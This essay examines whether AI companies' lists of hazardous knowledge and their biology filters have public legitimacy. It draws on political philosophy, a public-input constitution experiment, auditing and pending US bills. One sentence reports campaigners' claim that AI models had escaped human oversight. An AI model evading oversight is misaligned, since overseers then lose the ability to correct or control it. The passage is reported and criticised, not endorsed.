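A rule-maker's power is legitimate if it has a good justification that the people subject to it could accept. Power can be lawful or effective without being legitimate, since the law can permit unjustified power and a dictator can run an efficient railway. AI companies' hazard lists appear to be lawful and may be effective, but some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners argue that they also need the public backing that people expect of public rules.

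Their argument has four premises:

1. A few companies' lists shape what a large share of people can learn or do.
2. Power with that much reach must be justifiable to the people under it.
3. Ownership, expertise and good results do not supply that justification by themselves.
4. A public process can supply it at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, AI companies should give up at least part of the job of defining hazardous knowledge.

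The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a second sense, to mean a widespread belief among those subject to a power that someone is exercising it rightfully. Researchers can measure this belief, but it can be mistaken. Abiri cites a study in which Chinese respondents saw policies as more legitimate when officials followed legal forms, even without independent courts and even when the policy was online censorship. An AI company could probably win some acceptance just by making its filter look more like law. Under the four premises, however, the lists must also deserve that acceptance.

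### Whether users can go elsewhere

For ordinary facts, the first premise overstates the companies' power, because users can switch to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the prompts that SecureBio wanted models to refuse. Anyone with the right hardware can also run an open-weight model at home, where no company's filter applies. Most people never ask an AI model about virology, and those whose questions Fable blocks usually get an answer from a weaker model.

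The case for public legitimacy is harder to dismiss when the help is most advanced. Anthropic says that Fable can give attackers help they can't get elsewhere. If so, a virologist whom the filter blocks can't get equally good help elsewhere either. Otherwise, the filter protects the public much less than Anthropic thinks. A company therefore can't easily argue both that its filter is vital and that users lose nothing because they can switch.

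One middle position is that honest users often have alternatives that attackers lack. A virologist can ask the bird flu specialist down the hall, while someone planning an attack may not dare to. Blocking an AI's answer therefore hinders the virologist much less than the attacker. This works for a scientist at a large university, but less well for a student or an independent researcher.

The number of alternatives may also shrink. If AI companies adopt the shared minimum standard that SecureBio's researchers want, the virologist will get the same refusal from all of them, and whoever wrote the standard will have much more power than any one company has now.

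The argument about switching also leaves out people who don't use the models. If a company restricts too little and someone uses its model to start a pandemic, the victims will include people who have never heard of the company. A farmer in Kenya can't avoid that risk by switching to a competitor. The first premise therefore holds for non-users with little qualification. Non-users might also want stricter lists, so people who demand public legitimacy aren't necessarily asking for fewer restrictions.

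### Whether a company is like a publisher

Someone could accept that the lists matter and still deny that companies owe anyone a justification for them. Newspaper editors leave out most of what they could print, and readers have no right to a hearing about it. Chemistry textbooks omit recipes for nerve gas, and nobody expects their writers to have a public mandate. On this view, an AI company that won't discuss virus engineering is deciding what information its own product provides, and a law that forced the product to answer such questions might violate the company's freedom of speech.

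But a right to decide doesn't show that a particular decision is justified. The comparison with a newspaper is also loose, because every reader of a newspaper sees the same pages and can compare them with a rival's, while an AI model writes a private answer to one person's question, on almost any subject. That makes it more like a reference librarian, and people expect a librarian who refuses a request to say why. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for automated systems that exercise power by determining what we may know, what we may have and what our options are. As Abiri explains, Lazar thinks that whoever designs and deploys these systems owes the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether that power is legitimate.

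The publisher comparison fits some of Anthropic's restrictions better than others. For example, the company hardly owes its rivals an explanation for blocking distillation. But Anthropic says that it restricts biology to protect the public. When a company restricts people for that reason, it is judging what is in the public's interest, so the public can reasonably ask why the company should make that judgment.

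A chemical supplier is perhaps a better comparison than a publisher. A supplier who turns away a suspicious customer also acts for public safety without any mandate, and most people would praise him for it. But there are many suppliers, each making a separate judgment, so a farmer wrongly refused by one can explain himself to another. An AI company applies one set of rules to millions of conversations. The second premise is therefore a matter of degree, convincing for the few companies with the most capable models and weak for a small firm whose product has many substitutes.

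### Whether good results are enough

The third premise is that none of three possible justifications is sufficient. Ownership is the easiest to reject because it explains why a company may refuse to sell something, but not why the company should decide how much pandemic risk other people bear. Expertise is necessary but insufficient. A biologist can say that growing wild bird flu in mammalian cells might adapt the virus, but she can't determine from her training how many vaccine researchers it is worth blocking to stop one attacker, because that depends on what people value.

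The argument that good results can justify a privately written filter is hard to dismiss. If a filter prevents a pandemic, the people it saves have little reason to care who wrote it. The argument is probably right in an emergency, when the alternative is mass death. In June 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Fable, that it considered dangerous, and no public body had a filter ready. Releasing Fable with a private filter was clearly better than releasing it with none.

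Good results are weaker as a permanent justification, because outsiders can't see them. A year without a biological attack could mean that the filter works or that nobody capable tried. Anthropic doesn't publish its biology classifier's miss rate, so the public has to take the company's word for the good results or have someone check them. Checking requires disclosure and outside review, which are much of what a public process would provide anyway.

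Lazar's other objection would apply even if everyone could see that the results were good. He argues that whether power is justified depends on how it is used and who holds it, as well as on the ends it serves. A benevolent stranger who secretly checked your mail might stop a letter bomb, but you could still object that nobody had given him the job. Most people might accept this for a week after a bombing, but probably not permanently.

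Abiri also draws a practical warning from social media platforms, which gave far more people a way to speak and organise but still faced a long public fight over why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when authorities explain them and seem neutral. This evidence applies less to filters than to laws, because a classifier blocks a question whether or not the user respects it, while a tax office depends on people's willingness to pay. Companies still need users' cooperation in other ways. Trusted access relies on honest applications, and a scientist who thinks the filter is arbitrary may move to an open model that nobody monitors.

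Campaigners more often say the results have been bad. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They cited AI models that had escaped human oversight and companies releasing products that endangered users. Unlike Lazar's argument, this one would weaken if the companies' record improved.

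### Two yardsticks

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew a useful distinction between two kinds of legitimacy while studying the European Union, whose rules bind many people who feel little connection to the officials behind them. Rules have input legitimacy when people have a say in them, directly or through elected representatives, and output legitimacy when they solve people's problems well. An independent central bank has fairly little input legitimacy and relies on output legitimacy.

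The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed another in the 1990s, for American health insurers deciding which treatments to cover. The situation is a close match for AI filters. A private company limits something people need, its customers disagree about values, and it still has to draw a line somewhere. Daniels and Sabin thought that people who disagreed about the line could accept it as fair under four conditions:

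- Publicity: the company makes its decisions and its reasons public.
- Relevant reasons: fair-minded people would agree that the reasons bear on the question.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the company can revise it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the company meets the other three conditions.

| | Export control | Biology policy | AI companies' lists |
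| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Congress passed the statute; officials can usually skip public comment | An elected president set the definition; White House staff widened it | Boards approve thresholds; staff write filters |
| Output | Hard to measure; leaves published facts alone | Too early to judge; early pauses hit tuberculosis work | Stops many open requests; misses hidden hazards |
| Publicity | List public; letters to companies confidential | Definition public; yearly reports on recommendations | Thresholds public; filter rules private |
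| Relevant reasons | Often brief | General, but reviewers weigh benefits too | Detailed on model risk; commercial motives mixed in |
| Appeal | Inside the department, with little court review | No special appeal for a refused grant | For banned accounts; rarely for blocked questions |
| Enforcement | Congress, and courts in constitutional cases | The White House oversees the agencies | States and the EU for frameworks; little for filters |

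The government regimes do better on input, but neither comes close to passing every test. AI companies publish longer explanations about their models than the Commerce Department does about most of its entries. People who want AI lists to meet the standard for public rules have to acknowledge that these government rules often don't meet it.

That is a reason to improve the government's rules, but it doesn't make the companies' rules as legitimate. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can rewrite the export statute. That control is weak, since few people vote based on how the government defines a controlled toxin, but the companies offer the public nothing equivalent, such as a way for users to replace Anthropic's board.

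The two standards also require different things of a company. Under Daniels and Sabin's conditions, a private firm could earn legitimacy without handing its list to the state if it published its categories and reasons, heard appeals from blocked scientists, and let an outside body check that the appeals were genuine. Under Scharpf's test, the same firm would still have almost no input legitimacy, because the people affected would have had no say in the rules.

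### What a public process costs

There are at least three objections to the fourth premise. First, governments often need years to correct a definition, while a company can rewrite its filter in weeks. Second, AI companies know more about their models than officials do, so officials will depend on them for advice, and the industry could come to control its regulator, a problem known as capture. Third, a government process may not be very public.

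The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the strongest counterexample to this premise, because it shows that moving a decision from a company to the government can add the power to punish without adding openness. The intrusion software dispute supports the premise, because members of the public caught an error in their comments that officials had missed.

Public control would also face a technical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation because its most important requirements, such as severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Somebody has to develop the tests before a regulator can enforce them. A public body that took over the thresholds now would inherit phrases like "significantly help" and have no better way to measure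 them.

The drawbacks of a public process depend heavily on which part of a list it covers. Deciding how many harmless questions a filter may block, or who qualifies for trusted access, takes no secret knowledge, and those decisions don't need revising every month. Publishing the exact text of a classifier constitution, however, would help attackers, and the company may have to change that text within days of finding a jailbreak. The fourth premise is plausible for the broad choices but probably false for the detailed text.

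### What 1,002 Americans asked for

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave and used the answers to write a constitution for a model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). This is the best-known attempt to give the public a say in an AI model's rules. The constitution covered the model's general conduct, so it was closer to Anthropic's public constitution for Claude than to the private document behind a safety classifier.

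The participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The team left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the team cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant.

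Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the team favoured statements that both groups supported over those that simply had the most votes. For each statement, the team estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two figures. If 90% of one group agrees and 50% of the other, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If 70% of each agrees, the score is 0.49, so the second statement ranks higher even though average support across the groups is the same. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with slightly more than 85% support in each group.

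This cut-off gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and about half the concepts overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), but the public model showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer.

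The experiment shows that a company can train a working model on rules from outside the company. It is much weaker evidence that the model obeys those rules, because the team had no direct measure of obedience. A later paper, *C3AI* (2025), noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. The team also made many choices itself, such as removing the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. Companies now watch for weapons research and ban accounts over it, so the public's view on whether they should report users would be useful.

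*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which most participants choose principles that govern everyone. The scoring method partly addresses this, since both groups have to agree. But it protects only groups that the software can detect. A sample of 1,002 adults would contain very few virologists, if any, and they wouldn't form a group of their own. Participants could have voted overwhelmingly to block all discussion of dangerous viruses, and virologists would barely have affected the score, even though they would have lost the most.

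Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and those conflicts cause most of the difficulty in writing a hazard list. Almost everyone wants a model that helps medical research and doesn't help terrorists, but that agreement doesn't settle whether the model should help someone grow bird flu in mammalian cells. Participants also voted without discussing the statements. A smaller panel that heard from biologists and security experts for several days could judge more carefully how many wrongful blocks are tolerable, though it still couldn't safely study the most dangerous examples.

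### Rules with a public author

Abiri would go further and let public institutions adopt the rules. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that citizens help write an AI constitution, subject to the same public debate and accountability as other important state decisions. The 2026 paper says such a document would include the model's purposes, the areas it must stay out of, and who may make exceptions and on what grounds. Public institutions would publish it with reasons and renew it on a schedule. Anyone could petition for a change, and the institution would have to respond.

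For private companies, Abiri suggests industry codes under a regulator's supervision, or professional bodies that already have public duties. Medical councils are one example of such bodies. Panels of representative citizens could advise, if the institution had to adopt their proposals or explain why it didn't. Because people in different countries trust different institutions, Abiri expects national rules with local additions to work better than a single global constitution.

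Abiri is sceptical of companies that copy the look of public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about posts and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri grants that this can make the decisions less arbitrary, but argues that it can't justify Meta having such power over speech. The same criticism applies to Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committees. They may well improve the companies' decisions, but the public didn't choose their members and can't remove them.

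The proposal is hardest to apply to hazardous knowledge, because Abiri wants public rulebooks, stable categories and advance notice of major changes. All three would help an attacker if they were detailed enough to show exactly where the restrictions begin. Abiri accepts substitutes where a full explanation of each decision isn't feasible. An institution could publish general principles, send a short letter of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and offer a predictable way to have it reconsidered. The virologist wouldn't need to see the classifier's rules if a qualified person reviewed her blocked request within a week and told her whether the work fell inside the restricted category.

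The 2024 paper says it doesn't offer a detailed institutional design, and the later one mostly offers principles. Neither specifies who would sit on the body that decides about virology, or how that body would review dangerous material without leaking it. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for a Pathogen Data Board is more specific on both points, but the board would cover new biological data from laboratories, not what a model may output.

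### Outside reviewers

Anthropic says in its own policy that third-party governance of all the relevant developers is probably the best arrangement, with voluntary reviews until that is in place. It wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

Williams and Freund noticed a gap in voluntary review under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The policy required outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. Anthropic said wider review wasn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations could do it. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them, for instance by promising to be a customer. They also argued that if Anthropic really thinks competition between developers is the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

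The government has since begun to require some of this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House group called the SI Force set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

Auditors mainly help with Daniels and Sabin's fourth condition, enforcement. They can find out whether a company follows its own rules and whether a redaction hides something important. But an auditor who measures a company against its own definition of danger has to accept that definition. A filter could pass every audit and still block far more or far less virology than the public would choose. The virologist would also learn nothing from an audit about her own blocked question.

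### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who decides what counts as dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the largest role. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Representative Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and that companies currently write their own rules. Under the discussion draft, models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators would work inside the companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Public officials, rather than companies, would write the standards, though they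 could still do so badly or in private.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles releases. Unlike the informal request over GPT-5.6, a licensing law would at least give a company something to challenge.

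Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how such a law could divide responsibility. It defined catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same figures and the same exclusion for information that is publicly accessible in a similar form. Companies would still have set their own thresholds, but a new under secretary would have written minimum requirements for their frameworks after public notice and comment. The largest developers would also have had to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were acceptable.

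Under the July bill, "acceptable" meant that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Whether they do is close to the central question about any hazard list, and the bill would have left it to a private verifier chosen by the developer. To guard against capture, the bill would have required verifiers to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and Congress's watchdog to report on the market every year.

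The July bill also let officials raise, but not lower, the computing threshold above which the law covers a model. This one-way rule, like the one for nuclear secrets, guards against an agency that keeps expanding its powers. It suits AI less well, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. The bill required officials to consider such gains, but if a dangerous model fell below the threshold, they would have had to ask Congress to act.

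The July bill's emergency powers look like a direct response to the June export order. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have had to state its basis and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could have requested a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and could then have gone to court.

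Those rules would have given Anthropic nearly everything Lutnick's letter lacked. Under the July bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by following them. But Lutnick had relied on export law, and a future Secretary might avoid the hearing by doing the same.

An older proposal, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would place mandatory testing in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department already decides what counts as a nuclear secret, so it has the experts and the secure rooms. It also has a long history of secrecy, which might make it a poor choice to run a process meant to earn public trust.

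None of these bills had become law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. At its average pace since 2023, Anthropic would revise its policy about four times in those 18 months. The July bill offered a hearing to developers but not to their users. The virologist could have commented on the draft rules for companies' frameworks, but if a classifier blocked her question about bird flu, she would still have had to raise it with the company.
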